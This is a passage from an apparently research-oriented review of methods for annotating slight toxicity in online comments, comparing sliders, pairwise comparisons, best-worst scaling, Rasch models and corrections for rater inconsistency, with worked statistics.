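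The test is a little unfair to workers who gave their own view. Someone who is certain that a face looks neutral can answer honestly and still be a poor match for what 50 people say. Chung and colleagues also expect the method to work best when answers vary because the item is ambiguous, not because people have different values, and toxicity involves both. Still, letting raters tick both "not at all toxic" and "slightly toxic" would be an easy way to record that a comment is near the boundary.

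### The price of a richer answer

Ranges take more time than single ratings. Chen and colleagues found that rating ten toxicity comments took a median of 592.5 seconds with ranges and 238 seconds with a single slider position, including training. Comparing all 45 pairs took 502 seconds. Collecting ranges therefore takes 20% less time than collecting single ratings and pairwise comparisons separately, which helps if both scores and pairwise relationships are needed. If only an average toxicity score is needed, two people could each rate the ten comments with single slider positions in less total time than one person needs for the ranges. Since people differ so much in where they place a comment, adding the second person would probably improve the average more than using ranges would.

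Choosing the items on the screen more carefully can also save time. *Efficient Online Scalar Annotation with Bounded Support* (Sakaguchi and Van Durme, 2018) introduces EASL, in which raters score five items together, each on its own slider. The program picks items whose scores are still uncertain and shows each one with others that seem similar, so raters spend less time on obvious contrasts. In tests where raters judged how common verbs are and how liberal or conservative political statements are, EASL needed about two ratings per item to match three ratings of items shown one at a time.

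EASL stores each item's score as a beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. Both start at 1. A score of $s$ adds $s$ to α and $1-s$ to β, and the peak of the curve is the current estimate:

$$\text{estimate} = \frac{\alpha - 1}{\alpha + \beta - 2}$$

EASL's score for a comment is always the average of its ratings. The width of the beta curve it fits to those ratings doesn't show whether raters agree. Two ratings of 0.3 give α = 1.6 and β = 2.4, and so do ratings of 0 and 0.6. Because the curves are identical, EASL can't distinguish a comment that everyone finds slightly toxic from one that divides people.

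Even plain sliders can help test classifiers. *Addressing the Binning Problem in Calibration Assessment through Scalar Annotations* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2024) uses them to check calibration, meaning whether a model's stated probabilities match people's answers. The usual check sorts predictions into groups, and the result can depend on how many groups there are. The paper instead gives each category a number, such as 0 for "no", 0.5 for "in the middle" and 1 for "yes". It then averages these numbers, weighted by the model's probabilities, and compares the result with people's slider scores for the same item.

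Jiang and colleagues' sliders also separated items in the same category. In a dataset of indirect answers to yes-or-no questions, "Should be!" scored 0.9 and "I might have to" scored 0.7, although both were labelled "probably yes". Measuring slight toxicity requires distinctions of this kind. The project used three raters per item, no more than one of its datasets had originally used for category labels. But the team first screened raters with five fairly clear examples and kept only those whose scores correlated above 0.6 with other people's. For toxicity, such a test would remove careless raters, but also some who sincerely hold a minority view of what is rude.

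## Is it more reliable to compare comments than to rate them one at a time?

A rater who picks the more toxic of two comments doesn't need to decide where toxicity begins, so a shifting threshold can't make their choices inconsistent. How toxic each comment seems to them can still vary. In experiments with words and faces, comparisons gave more repeatable scores than the same number of ratings, but each comparison involved more reading. None of the studies of offensive or hateful comments described below tested whether raters make the same choice when they see the same comparison again.

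### A choice without a threshold

Suppose three raters all perceive the toxicity of the both-parties comment as 0.3 and that of a crude personal insult as 0.7, but their thresholds for calling a comment toxic are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The first rater labels both comments toxic, the second only the insult, and the third neither. All three would still pick the insult if asked which comment is more toxic.

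Comparisons also help when a rater's threshold changes over time. *You are an expert annotator* (2024) notes that raters may reinterpret part of a scale after seeing more examples. In *Ruddit*, Hada, Sudhir and colleagues (2021) argue that comparisons reduce the effect of vicious comments seen earlier, because a rater can still tell which of two milder comments is worse.

Momentary noise remains. If it affects each comment independently with standard deviation $s$, the difference between two impressions has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,s$. The chance that a rater picks comment A as more toxic than comment B is then

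$$P(A > B) = \Phi\left(\frac{m_A - m_B}{\sqrt{2}\,s}\right)$$

The threshold $t$ has dropped out, but the answer is still close to a coin flip when the two comments are about equally toxic:

| Distance from the threshold, or between the two comments | Chance that two yes-or-no labels differ | Chance that two comparisons differ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 standard deviation | 27% | 36% |
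| 2 standard deviations | 4.4% | 14% |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.3% | 3% |

At the same distance, comparisons are less stable than labels because each comparison depends on two noisy impressions instead of one. But the middle column assumes a perfectly steady threshold, which real raters don't have. The last column is also probably too pessimistic, since a bad mood that makes both comments seem worse doesn't change the difference between them.

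### From pairs to scores

Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues (2023), in *Crowdsourcing Subjective Annotations Using Pairwise Comparisons Reduces Bias and Error*, turn such choices into scores with the Elo system, best known from chess. Each comment is a player, and it wins a match when a rater picks it as the more toxic of two. All comments start with the same rating. Before each match, the system uses the current ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$ to predict A's chance of winning:

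$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Afterwards, A's rating changes by $k(S_A - E_A)$, where $k$ sets the step size and $S_A$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. B's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. If A is 200 points ahead of B, its predicted chance of winning is 76%. With $k = 32$, A gains about 8 points for a win and drops about 24 for a loss. Raters may also call the two equal, which counts as half a win and moves the ratings closer together.

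Narimanzadeh and colleagues tested comparing items against majority voting in a simulation with 512 items and 100 raters. Each rater had their own threshold and their own view of each item. For the majority vote, three raters labelled each item. The researchers checked how well each method identified the items with above-average true scores.

The more the raters' thresholds varied, the better comparisons did relative to votes. Comparisons still did better when the researchers increased the votes per item from three to as many as 13 and allowed the same number of comparisons. When raters differed in how they perceived the items, the two methods did equally well with the same number of answers, and comparisons did better only when they outnumbered votes. Letting raters answer "equal" for close pairs improved accuracy up to a point, beyond which raters called too many pairs equal and their answers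 provided too little information.

These gains concern differences between people. Each simulated rater perceives an item the same way every time, without momentary noise, so an attentive rater never contradicts themselves. Majority voting is also easy to beat because it ignores the size of the majority. An average of graded ratings would have been harder to beat.

Narimanzadeh and colleagues also collected real comparisons, but only to find out how many a project needs. Crowd workers saw pairs drawn from 41 Twitter conversations about climate change and chose the conversation in each pair with more disagreement. The researchers collected two answers for each of the 820 possible pairs, then checked how well smaller random samples reproduced the full result. The number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy grew roughly in proportion to $N \log N$, where $N$ is the number of items. Going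 from 1,000 items to 2,000 would therefore take about 2.2 times as many comparisons, while the number of possible pairs would quadruple.

### Best-worst scaling

Best-worst scaling gives more information per answer. A rater sees several comments, usually four, and picks the most toxic and the least toxic. Suppose the four are a thank-you note, a polite correction, "That's a pretty dumb argument" and a crude personal insult. If the rater picks the insult as most toxic and the thank-you note as least, we know the order of five of the six possible pairs, all except the correction and the remark about the argument.

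Each comment appears in several sets with different companions. Its score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{times chosen most toxic} - \text{times chosen least toxic}}{\text{times shown}}$$

Scores run from −1 to 1. If we add the both-parties comment to the other four, there are five possible sets of four, and each comment appears in four of them. A rater who finds the both-parties comment worse than the correction but milder than the remark about the argument, and who answers consistently, produces these scores:

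| Comment | Chosen most toxic | Chosen least toxic | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thank-you note | 0 | 4 | −1 |
| Polite correction | 0 | 1 | −0.25 |
| Both-parties comment | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "That's a pretty dumb argument" | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Crude personal insult | 4 | 0 | 1 |

The slightly toxic comment now ranks between the neutral correction and the abusive insult, although the rater never had to say whether it was toxic. But these scores show only the order, so the insult would still score 1 if it were a death threat.

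Raters' inconsistency and disagreement provide the information about how far apart two comments are. Suppose that 40% of raters find the both-parties comment worse than the remark about the argument. They would pick it as most toxic in the one set without the insult, so its average score would rise from 0 to 0.10 and the remark's would fall from 0.25 to 0.15. Hada and colleagues therefore treat disagreement over close pairs as useful and don't use ordinary agreement measures, which would count it as error.

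However, a score near 0 can hide disagreement, just as an average of slider marks can. Raters may never have picked the comment, or they may have picked it equally often as the most and the least toxic. A dataset should therefore include the individual choices as well as the scores.

### Do comparisons give steadier scores?

Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared the two methods in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (2017). Crowd workers judged how positive or negative 3,207 English words and short phrases were. In one version, 20 workers rated each term on a nine-point scale from −4 to 4. In the other, ten workers compared the terms in each of 6,414 sets of four. Each version therefore used about 64,000 answers.

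The researchers measured split-half reliability by dividing the answers at random into two halves, scoring every term separately from each half, and correlating the two sets of scores. The correlation was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. The gap was wider with fewer answers. Best-worst scaling reached 0.95 with three answers per term in each half, while ratings needed ten.

The largest difference was on 83 positive phrases that contain a negation, such as "nothing wrong". Reliability was 0.79 for best-worst scaling and 0.17 for ratings. Many of these phrases are probably mildly positive and close together on the scale, so they are the experiment's closest match to mildly toxic comments that differ only slightly in toxicity.

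Part of the overall advantage may come from how the researchers split the data, because both halves contained answers about the same sets of four terms. If a term appeared mostly beside very positive words, its score would be too low in both halves, and this shared error would make the halves agree. Best-worst scaling also saves less work than it seems to, because with three answers per term, workers read each term 12 times, compared with ten times for the ratings.

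Split-half reliability measures whether two groups of answers produce the same order, not whether each person would give the same answer again. Kiritchenko and Mohammad tested individual consistency only for the rating scale. Workers rated 180 terms twice, between a few minutes and a few days apart, and gave a different rating 37% of the time. Ratings that changed moved by 1.27 points on average, and changes became more common as the time between ratings increased. These figures show that individuals rate inconsistently, but without a similar test of best-worst scaling, they don't show whether comparing terms would help.

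Burton, Burton and colleagues (2019), in *Best-worst scaling improves measurement of first impressions*, tested each method by having people judge the same faces twice. In one experiment, 332 people judged how distinctive 30 faces were in two sessions at least three days apart. Half rated each face from 1 to 9. The other half used best-worst scaling, picking the most and least distinctive of five faces 30 times per session, with new groupings in the second session. The average correlation between a person's first and second scores was 0.66 for best-worst scaling and 0.53 for ratings. In a second experiment, on how trustworthy faces looked, the correlations were 0.76 and 0.63.

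These are the most relevant figures for self-agreement, but the two methods didn't use equal amounts of information. In the first experiment, each best-worst score came from five appearances of a face, while each rating came from one. Averaging two equally noisy ratings raises a reliability of $r$ to $2r/(1+r)$, so 0.53 would become 0.69 and 0.63 would become 0.77. Rating every face twice per session might therefore have worked as well as best-worst scaling, if people didn't just repeat their first rating from memory. On the other hand, the correlation wouldn't fall if someone rated every face one point higher in the second session, so the test misses one kind of drift that comparisons avoid.

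Repeated small choices also seem to work better than one long ranking. Liang, Glover and Hawkins (2026), in *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking*, asked people twice within minutes about the importance of ten life values, such as security and tradition. They measured how well each person's two orderings agreed using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. It averaged 0.69 for best-worst scaling and 0.47 for ranking all ten values at once. In the full rankings, the value in sixth place changed 81% of the time, compared with 54% for the value in first place. In a ranking of comments, slightly toxic ones would often be in the unstable middle, between the harmless and the vicious.

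### Scoring Reddit comments

*Towards Ethics by Design in Online Abusive Content Detection* (2020) proposed using comparisons to label how severe abuse is, instead of sorting text into abusive and non-abusive. Hada and colleagues did this a year later for 6,000 Reddit comments. Comparing every pair would have taken about 18 million judgments, so they generated 12,000 sets of four comments, with each comment in eight sets. Six crowd workers judged each set, and 725 people took part in total.

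The instructions defined offensive language broadly, including hurtful sarcasm and name-calling, and encouraged raters to follow their instincts. Scores ranged from −1 for the most supportive comments to 1 for the most offensive. Split-half reliability was 0.88, or 0.86 when calculated from the order of the comments alone. These figures are lower than those for single words, but high for a subject people disagree about so much.

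The scores do distinguish between mild comments. An irritable reply that ends "So, care to answer that question again?" scored 0.08. A comment asking a politician "did you finally just grow a brain?" scored 0.52, and an obscene tirade against supporters of a rival candidate scored 0.96. A yes-or-no form would probably put the last two in the same category and might group the first with friendly comments.

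It is less certain how reliably the scores separate similar comments. About 86% of the comments scored between −0.5 and 0.5, but the reliability figures cover the whole range, including very kind and very abusive comments that are easy to tell apart. Hada and colleagues trained three classifiers, and the best one's predictions correlated with the scores at 0.89 on the full dataset but at 0.78 without the extremes. Agreement between people may well fall in the same way.

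The lower half of the scale also measures how supportive a comment is. Raters had to choose the "least offensive (most supportive)" comment, so a warm message scores below a plain statement of fact even if neither is offensive. A score of 0 therefore doesn't mark where offence starts.

### Can a slider do as well?

Best-worst scaling may not be worth the extra work if a method that takes less work gives nearly the same order. Han, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Baby Bear* on Amazon product reviews, using an iterated version of best-worst scaling as the standard. A rater first picks the most positive and most negative of four reviews. Those two become markers, and each later set combines them with two new reviews. The answers sort all the reviews into three groups: above the upper marker, below the lower one, or between them. The process then repeats within each group, producing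 27 ordered groups after three rounds.

The researchers compared the result with direct ratings of 100 reviews on a seven-step scale, a slider, and a visual analogue scale (a blank line that raters click). Ten people rated each review on each scale. The researchers also tried versions with separate questions for positive and negative feelings.

When Han and colleagues used only one person's answer per review, the ordinary slider came closest to the iterated ranking. It was also the fastest form. In other tests, it had little advantage over the seven-step scale. Both had a reliability of 0.74 for a single rating, compared with 0.64 for the blank line, and their averages each correlated at 0.88 with the reviewers' own star ratings. Separate questions for positive and negative feelings took longer and mostly did worse.

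Han and colleagues conclude that researchers can comfortably use direct ratings instead of best-worst scaling on large collections. That is reasonable for product reviews, which range from very positive to very negative and often state their opinion outright. Slight toxicity is harder to judge. When the team used the slider to rate chatbot replies, the correlation between raters was only about 0.3, and they didn't check whether best-worst scaling would have done better. The results for negated phrases in Kiritchenko and Mohammad's experiment suggest that comparisons help most when items are similar or hard to interpret, so the result for reviews may not carry over to borderline comments.

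### Where does toxicity begin?

A ranking can't show where to draw the line between toxic and not toxic. In *Annotating Hate Speech*, Poletto, Basile and colleagues (2019) labelled 4,000 Italian tweets about immigrants, Muslims and Roma in three ways. With a yes-or-no question, about 16% of the tweets counted as hateful. To turn best-worst scores into the same two categories, the researchers had to choose a cut-off. In the data they used to train classifiers, 45% of the tweets counted as hateful with a cut-off at 0, 13% at 0.5, and 4% at 0.75.

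Narimanzadeh and colleagues use the average item as the cutoff, so they don't have to choose one. This makes sense in a simulation where half the items are truly above the cutoff. But only 7% of the comments in Jigsaw's collection count as toxic, so using the average there would label many harmless comments toxic.

A comment's score also depends on which comments it is compared with. If the both-parties comment appears only with four crude insults, raters will choose it as least toxic every time and it will score −1. If it appears only with four thank-you notes, they will choose it as most toxic and it will score 1. The score can change this way even if the raters' view of the comment hasn't. Glenn, Jacobs and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Viability of Best-worst Scaling and Categorical Data Label Annotation Tasks* that a project that adds comments later therefore can't simply combine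 the old and new scores.

Anchors can deal with much of this. Burton and colleagues suggest adding questions that fix a point on each person's scale, such as how trustworthy someone must look before the rater would lend them money. For toxicity, raters could say after each set whether they would call all, some or none of the comments toxic, which would show roughly where their threshold falls in the ranking. Researchers can also include the same few anchor comments, from polite to vicious, among both the old and the new comments, and use them to line up the two sets of scores. These anchors resemble the example comments on the slider that Chen and colleagues tested.

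Anchor questions require raters to apply a threshold again, and that threshold drifts as much as before. The drift affects where the line between toxic and non-toxic comments falls, but not the order of the comments. Researchers can estimate the line from many answers at once and move it later, as with any graded score.

Comparing comments doesn't remove disagreements about what toxicity means, either. A rater who switches between Jigsaw's two criteria, rudeness and driving people away, may still reverse their ranking of two comments. Burton and colleagues suggest that people may find it easier to keep to one interpretation when they see several items together, but they didn't test this.

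### More reading for each answer

Glenn and colleagues timed categorisation and best-worst scaling on messages in which employees praise their coworkers. Four trained linguists looked for hidden bias, as in "You're a great engineer for a woman!" They took about 25 seconds to categorise a sentence and 60 seconds to judge a set of four. There were about twice as many sets as sentences, so 107 sentences took 45 minutes to categorise and 3.5 hours with best-worst scaling, about 4.5 times as long.

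The longer best-worst task added little to the simple labels. The share of linguists who had flagged a sentence as biased correlated at 0.72 with its best-worst score, so Glenn and colleagues recommend keeping everyone's simple labels and using that share instead. The share works less well for slight toxicity, because it is zero for any comment that falls below everyone's threshold.

If 7% of comments are toxic and researchers group them at random, about three-quarters of sets of four will contain no toxic comments. Raters then have to choose the most toxic of four harmless comments, so their answers will be partly arbitrary.

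Where toxic comments are common, the extra reading is hard on raters. In Hada and colleagues' design, raters saw each comment 48 times in total, compared with five times in Kumar and colleagues' survey. Hada and colleagues warned raters about the content, limited how much each person could do, and used comments that Reddit's moderators had already let through. Only 25 comments scored in the top tenth of the range. At 48 viewings each, that makes 1,200 viewings among 725 people, so the paper's statement that more than 99.95% of raters saw none of these comments can't be right.

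To reduce both the time and the exposure, researchers can first ask a quick yes-or-no question and then compare only the comments that somebody flags, as Glenn and colleagues did. But this filters out much of the slight toxicity, as does asking about degree only after a "toxic" answer. Even with five raters, the comment at 0.30 in the earlier example would have only about a one-in-ten chance of being flagged.

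## Can graded scores be computed from coarse labels?

If three of ten raters call a comment toxic, the comment has a graded score of 0.3, although nobody gave a graded answer. Statistical models can improve on this score by correcting for how strict each rater is or how often raters contradict themselves. But unless the same raters label the same comments more than once, the models need assumptions to separate lasting disagreement between raters from wavering by individual raters.

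### The share of raters who say "toxic"

The scores in Civil Comments are shares of this kind, and they can hide the same difference as the earlier score of 0.4. Suppose two comments both score 0.3. Three of ten raters always object to the first, and the other seven never do. All ten find the second borderline, and each objects to it 30% of the time. In the threshold model, the second comment lies about half a standard deviation below every rater's threshold, which makes it a much better example of slight toxicity than the first.

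If the ten raters labeled both comments again, self-agreement would be 100% on the first comment and would average 58% (0.3² + 0.7²) on the second. The chance that all ten would repeat their labels on the second comment is less than half a percent.

The share is also imprecise when few people rate a comment. In the Civil Comments threads that *"You" Is Not Toxic* analyses, 66% of comments have just four raters, so they can only score 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Suppose 30% of all potential raters would call a comment toxic. There is a 24% chance that none of its four raters will call it toxic, and a 35% chance that at least two will, which is enough to label it toxic at the usual cut-off of one half. The standard error of the score is 0.23 with four raters and 0.14 with ten. Reducing it to 0.05 would take 84 raters.

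Asking the same raters again makes the score more precise for only one of the two comments. If ten raters label the borderline comment twice, the standard error falls from 0.14 to 0.10. For the comment on which raters have settled opinions, it stays at 0.14 because each rater gives the same label again, so only new raters would add information.

### Correcting for strict and lenient raters

A comment's share also depends on who rates it. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, tried to remove this effect from hate speech labels. Their method belongs to a family of models that Georg Rasch introduced in 1960 to separate a pupil's ability from the difficulty of the exam questions. Here the comment takes the place of the pupil, and its hatefulness takes the place of ability.

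*The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) describes data from 11,143 crowd workers, who each rated 26 comments from a collection of 50,070. For each comment, they answered ten questions with ordered answers, covering sentiment, disrespect, insult, humiliation, inferior status, dehumanisation, violence, genocide, whether the comment attacks or defends a group, and whether it is hate speech. It takes much less for a comment to count as disrespectful than as a call for genocide. Because the questions have different thresholds, ten coarse answers can place a comment more finely than one.

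The model describes the choice between each answer and the next milder one:

$$\log\frac{p_{nijk}}{p_{nij(k-1)}} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \alpha_j - \tau_k$$

Here $p_{nijk}$ is the chance that rater $j$ gives comment $n$ the answer $k$ on question $i$. The terms on the right are:

- $\theta_n$, how hateful the comment is, which becomes its score
- $\delta_i$, the difficulty of the question
- $\alpha_j$, how much the rater requires before choosing a more hateful answer
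- $\tau_k$, the extra difficulty of moving up from answer $k-1$ to answer $k$

Kennedy and colleagues call $\alpha_j$ the rater's "severity", in the sense that a severe examiner gives low marks. A rater with a high $\alpha_j$ gives comments lower scores, and is therefore more lenient towards them.

For a question with only two answers, the formula becomes

$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_n - \delta_i - \alpha_j - \tau_k)}}$$

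This is nearly the same as the threshold model, with a slightly different curve. The comment's $\theta$ replaces the typical perceived toxicity $m$, and the other three terms add up to the threshold $t$.

If $\theta$, $\delta$ and $\tau$ are all 0, a rater with $\alpha = -1$ answers "yes" 73% of the time and a rater with $\alpha = 1$ does so 27% of the time. The comment's share of "yes" answers would therefore average 0.73 if all four of its raters had $\alpha = -1$, and 0.27 if all four had $\alpha = 1$. The model estimates each rater's $\alpha$ from all their answers, so it can give the comment about the same $\theta$ in both cases.

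This works only if the raters' comments overlap. If two groups of raters had no comments in common, the model couldn't separate the raters' leniency from the mildness of their comments. Kennedy and colleagues therefore sent each comment to four raters, mixed with different comments each time. Every rater also saw six comments from a shared reference set that ranged from supportive to genocidal.

The resulting scores had a reliability of 94%, so estimation error accounted for about 6% of the variation between them. That is enough to distinguish five or six levels of hatefulness. But the researchers deliberately included many very hateful and very supportive comments, which are easy to tell apart, so reliability would probably be lower among mild comments alone.

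An earlier, longer version of the paper, *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*, gives scores for example comments. A comment telling someone to get a job at a sports shop scored −0.50, one suggesting that being Arab explained people's behaviour scored 0.90, one abusing a "useless immigrant" scored 1.18, and a racist threat to hang someone scored 2.55. Unlike the steps of a Likert scale, the differences between these scores have a fixed meaning. On any question, a rater's odds of choosing an answer over the next milder one are about four times as high for the comment about Arabs as for the sports shop comment, and about 1.3 times as high for the "useless immigrant" comment as for the comment about Arabs.

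Some questions needed more answer options than others. Sachdeva and colleagues report that the team kept all five options for sentiment and respect, reduced insult to four and humiliation to three, and cut dehumanisation, violence and genocide to two. The team made these changes to improve the model's fit, and agreement between raters also rose. Extra options therefore seem most useful for milder qualities, such as disrespect, where a slightly toxic comment would differ from a harmless one. Sachdeva and colleagues recommend the same approach for toxicity, though it would need its own questions, perhaps about rudeness, contempt and the wish to leave the discussion.

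### What the Rasch model assumes about consistency

The model allows for disagreement between raters, and a strict rater and a lenient one should give different answers to the same comment. But Kennedy and colleagues want each rater to interpret the questions consistently, because a single number, $\alpha_j$, summarises how that person rates. If a rater becomes stricter halfway through, the model averages the two standards and gives a score that is slightly wrong for both halves.

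The model also assumes that all raters are equally noisy. In the threshold model, $s$ is smaller for a careful rater than for a hurried one, but the Rasch formula has no such term. Kennedy and colleagues rejected models with a separate slope for each question because the curves for two questions could then cross, and which one was harder would depend on the comment. With a single slope, the formula also can't describe one rater as steadier than another.

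Inconsistency is therefore used only to exclude raters. A fit statistic compares the randomness in a rater's answers with the amount the model predicts, and its expected value is 1. Sachdeva and colleagues report that the team dropped raters who scored below 0.37 or above 1.9, along with those who finished too quickly or failed other checks. These filters removed about a quarter of the raters and a fifth of the comments, leaving 8,472 raters and 39,565 comments.

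The fit statistic is computed from a rater's answers to different comments and questions, so it doesn't show whether they would judge the same comment the same way twice. A rater who always excuses jokes about religion but objects strongly to everything else may be perfectly consistent. The model would still treat some of their answers as random, because it describes the rater with a single number, which can't capture both habits.

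A rater answers all ten questions in a single viewing of the comment, so a bad mood at the time may make all ten answers harsher. The model treats the answers as independent after accounting for the comment, question and rater, so it can overstate the score's precision. A single viewing also isn't enough to distinguish a passing reaction to a comment from a lasting one.

High reliability also doesn't prove that a score measures the right thing. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) points out that raters can agree because they all misread a concept or follow the same flawed instructions. For example, if every rater took coarse language as a sign of hatred, a Rasch model could give friendly swearing a precise but misleading score.

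### Extracting stable opinions

Another method starts from how often raters contradict themselves. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) aims to estimate how many people would agree with a classifier's decisions once slips and wavering were removed. It defines a rater's primary label as the label they would give most often if they labelled the same comment attentively many times, with no memory of earlier answers.

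Jigsaw's collection is unusually suitable because it contains 100,696 repeat labels. The method uses them in four steps:

1. **Measure how often labels change.** Gordon and colleagues sorted the comments into 20 groups by their share of "toxic" labels and found the rate $r$ at which raters changed their answers in each group.
2. **Estimate the flip rate.** If a rater departs from their primary label with probability $f$ on each viewing, two labels differ with probability $r = 2f(1-f)$, so $f = (1-\sqrt{1-2r})/2$.
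3. **Correct the share.** If $p^*$ is the share of raters whose primary label is "toxic", the expected share of "toxic" labels is $p = (1-f)p^* + f(1-p^*)$. Solving this gives $p^* = (p-f)/(1-2f)$, with 0 as the lowest allowed value.
4. **Build a new test.** For each comment, the method draws ten labels at random according to $p^*$ and compares the classifier's answer with each of them.

Among comments that 55–60% of raters called toxic, people changed 29.1% of their labels, which gives a flip rate of 17.6%. If six of ten raters call such a comment toxic, the corrected share is (0.6 − 0.176) / (1 − 0.352), or about 65%.

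These figures also provide large-scale evidence about toxicity, which the small relabelling studies could not. Two different raters would disagree about this comment 48% of the time, so by the calculation used for those studies, about 60% of the variation in its labels came from individual raters being inconsistent. Yet an estimated 35% of raters would still have "not toxic" as their primary label. Raters can therefore contradict themselves frequently on a comment and still have a large, lasting difference of opinion about it.

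The average flip rate in Jigsaw's data was 12.2%, which corresponds to raters changing roughly a fifth of their labels on a second viewing. That is high for a collection of mostly harmless comments. But Jigsaw had sought extra raters for uncertain comments, so the repeated comments probably include more uncertain ones than a random sample would.

### When there are no repeat labels

For datasets in which raters label each comment only once, Gordon and colleagues infer the flip rate with an algorithm like those that recommend films. It predicts each rater's label from the labels of people who usually agree with them. If it predicted everyone's primary label correctly, its only errors would be the flips, so the researchers treat its error rate as the flip rate.

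The results are much less reliable than real repeats. On Jigsaw's data, the inferred flip rate was 16.3%, compared with 12.2% from repeats. On a dataset of websites with adult content, it was 22.6%, compared with 5.4%. The algorithm can't predict a stable opinion that nobody similar shares, so it may count a person's sincere minority view as inconsistency. It also has little data when each person has rated only a few comments.

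### Why toxicity classifiers scored so much lower

Gordon and colleagues measured classifiers partly by ROC AUC, the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen toxic comment a higher score than a randomly chosen non-toxic one, with ties counting as half. A perfect classifier has an ROC AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The best published model for Jigsaw's task reached 0.95 when majority labels were treated as correct.

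The paper's headline comparison is between 0.95 and 0.73, but the two scores belong to different models. The 0.73 is for a hypothetical classifier that always gives the majority's answer, which would score 1 on the usual test and 0.734 on the new one. The researchers also tested a real neural network, whose score fell from 0.973 to 0.726.

The imaginary classifier does so badly because it leaves out minority opinions. It correctly identifies about 97% of the "not toxic" primary labels but only 49% of the "toxic" ones. About half of all lasting "toxic" opinions concern comments that most raters call "not toxic", so a majority label omits them. This lowers the ROC AUC, which for a classifier that answers only yes or no is the average of the two percentages.

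Removing inconsistency raised the imaginary classifier's score by less than 0.04, from 0.697 with the original individual labels to 0.73. Most of the gap between 0.73 and 1 comes from estimated differences between people.

Gordon and colleagues present an ROC AUC of 0.734 as the limit for any classifier. That limit is reasonable if a platform must decide whether to remove each comment, but a classifier that gives graded scores can exceed it. Imagine that half of all comments offend nobody and the other half consistently offend the same 40% of raters. The majority's answer is always "not toxic", so a classifier that repeats it has an ROC AUC of 0.5. A classifier that gives the second group of comments higher scores reaches 0.81.

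To check the method, the researchers used 2,662 cases in which a rater had labelled the same comment at least three times, taking the rater's most common answer as the primary label. The correction closed 27% of the gap between the estimated accuracy and the accuracy based on these better labels, and 36% of the gap for ROC AUC.

One source of error is that the formula uses a single flip rate for every rater and both answers. Suppose five raters never call a comment toxic and five do so 60% of the time. On average, 30% of labels are "toxic" and 24% change between viewings. The formula estimates that 22% of raters have "toxic" as their primary label, but the true figure is 50%. The estimate is too low because all the flips come from raters who usually call the comment toxic, while the formula applies the same flip rate to both groups. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that uneven flip rates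 can cause errors but expect large ones to be rare.

A more basic problem for measuring slight toxicity is that a primary label is still yes or no. The method works as intended on the two comments that score 0.3. The first stays at 0.3 because no rater contradicts themselves. The second has a flip rate of 30%, so its corrected score is 0. That is right as a count of people whose usual answer is "toxic", but it omits the fact that all ten raters came close to objecting. The raw share of 0.3 is a better guide to how toxic the second comment seems, provided that repeat labels have shown why it is 0.3.

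### Separating difficulty, tendency and noise

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, propose a broader framework. It separates several things that a flip rate or a single measure of strictness combines. They write the label that rater $i$ gives to item $j$ on occasion $t$ as

$$Y_{ijt} \sim f(\mu_j + \delta_{ij},\ \beta_j,\ \rho_i,\ \sigma_{ijt})$$

The term $\mu_j$ is the interpretation that people share, and the function $f$ turns the combined influences into one of the available answers. The table explains the other terms with the paper's own examples about offensive language, and adds the data needed to estimate each:

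| Source of variation | Example | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Personal interpretation, $\delta_{ij}$ | One rater always finds "You're being ridiculous" offensive and another never does | Repeat labels from several raters on the same comment |
| Shared difficulty, $\beta_j$ | Two raters both waver over "Oh, that's just perfect" | Several raters per comment, and repeats to show that they waver |
| Rater tendency, $\rho_i$ | One rater regularly misses sarcasm, as in "Whatever you say, boss" | Many comments per rater, overlapping with other people's |
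| Momentary noise, $\sigma_{ijt}$ | A rater mislabels "That's the dumbest thing I've ever heard" once, then corrects it | Repeat labels from the same rater on the same comment |

With one label from each rater, we can estimate how much comments differ and how much raters differ in general. We can't separate personal interpretation from momentary noise, because both affect one person's reaction to one comment. The same problem arises with the score of 0.3. Raters disagree about the settled comment because their personal interpretations, $\delta_{ij}$, differ, while the borderline comment has large momentary noise, $\sigma_{ijt}$, for everyone.

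Even with repeated labels, the framework does not separate ambiguous comments from clear ones that fall close to everyone's threshold. To tell them apart, researchers would also need to ask for a graded rating or the reason for each answer.

Chew and colleagues tested the framework on language inference, not toxicity. For 500 pairs of sentences, four people had decided whether one sentence followed from the other and explained their answers. Two months later, they judged whether everyone's labels and explanations, including their own, made sense. The data therefore show whether a rater still accepts an answer, which isn't quite the same as whether they would give it again.

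The results depended heavily on how the researchers defined an error. When they counted any departure from the consensus, differences between items were the largest source of variation, with a standard deviation of 0.74 on the model's scale, compared with 0.30 for raters. When they instead counted answers that the rater later rejected, the standard deviations were 0.05 for items and 1.19 for raters. Compared with other items, ambiguous items had about nine times the odds of an error under the first definition but lower odds under the second. Raters seem to have stood by their answers to ambiguous items even when others disagreed.

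Chew and colleagues conclude that individual interpretations explain the disagreement in this dataset better than a single truth does. But four people are too few to measure precisely how much raters differ. The evidence about momentary noise is even weaker. One model included a term for the round of labelling (standard deviation 0.22), but a difference between rounds is more like a drifting standard than one person wavering over one item. The model based on people's own later judgments has no separate term for momentary noise.

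For toxicity, the framework is most useful for planning what to collect. A project could have each rater label a few dozen comments that others also label, then show them some of those comments again several weeks later. Repeating a tenth of the labels would add only a tenth to the cost and let the project estimate momentary noise across the collection, though not precisely for every comment.

### Training on soft labels

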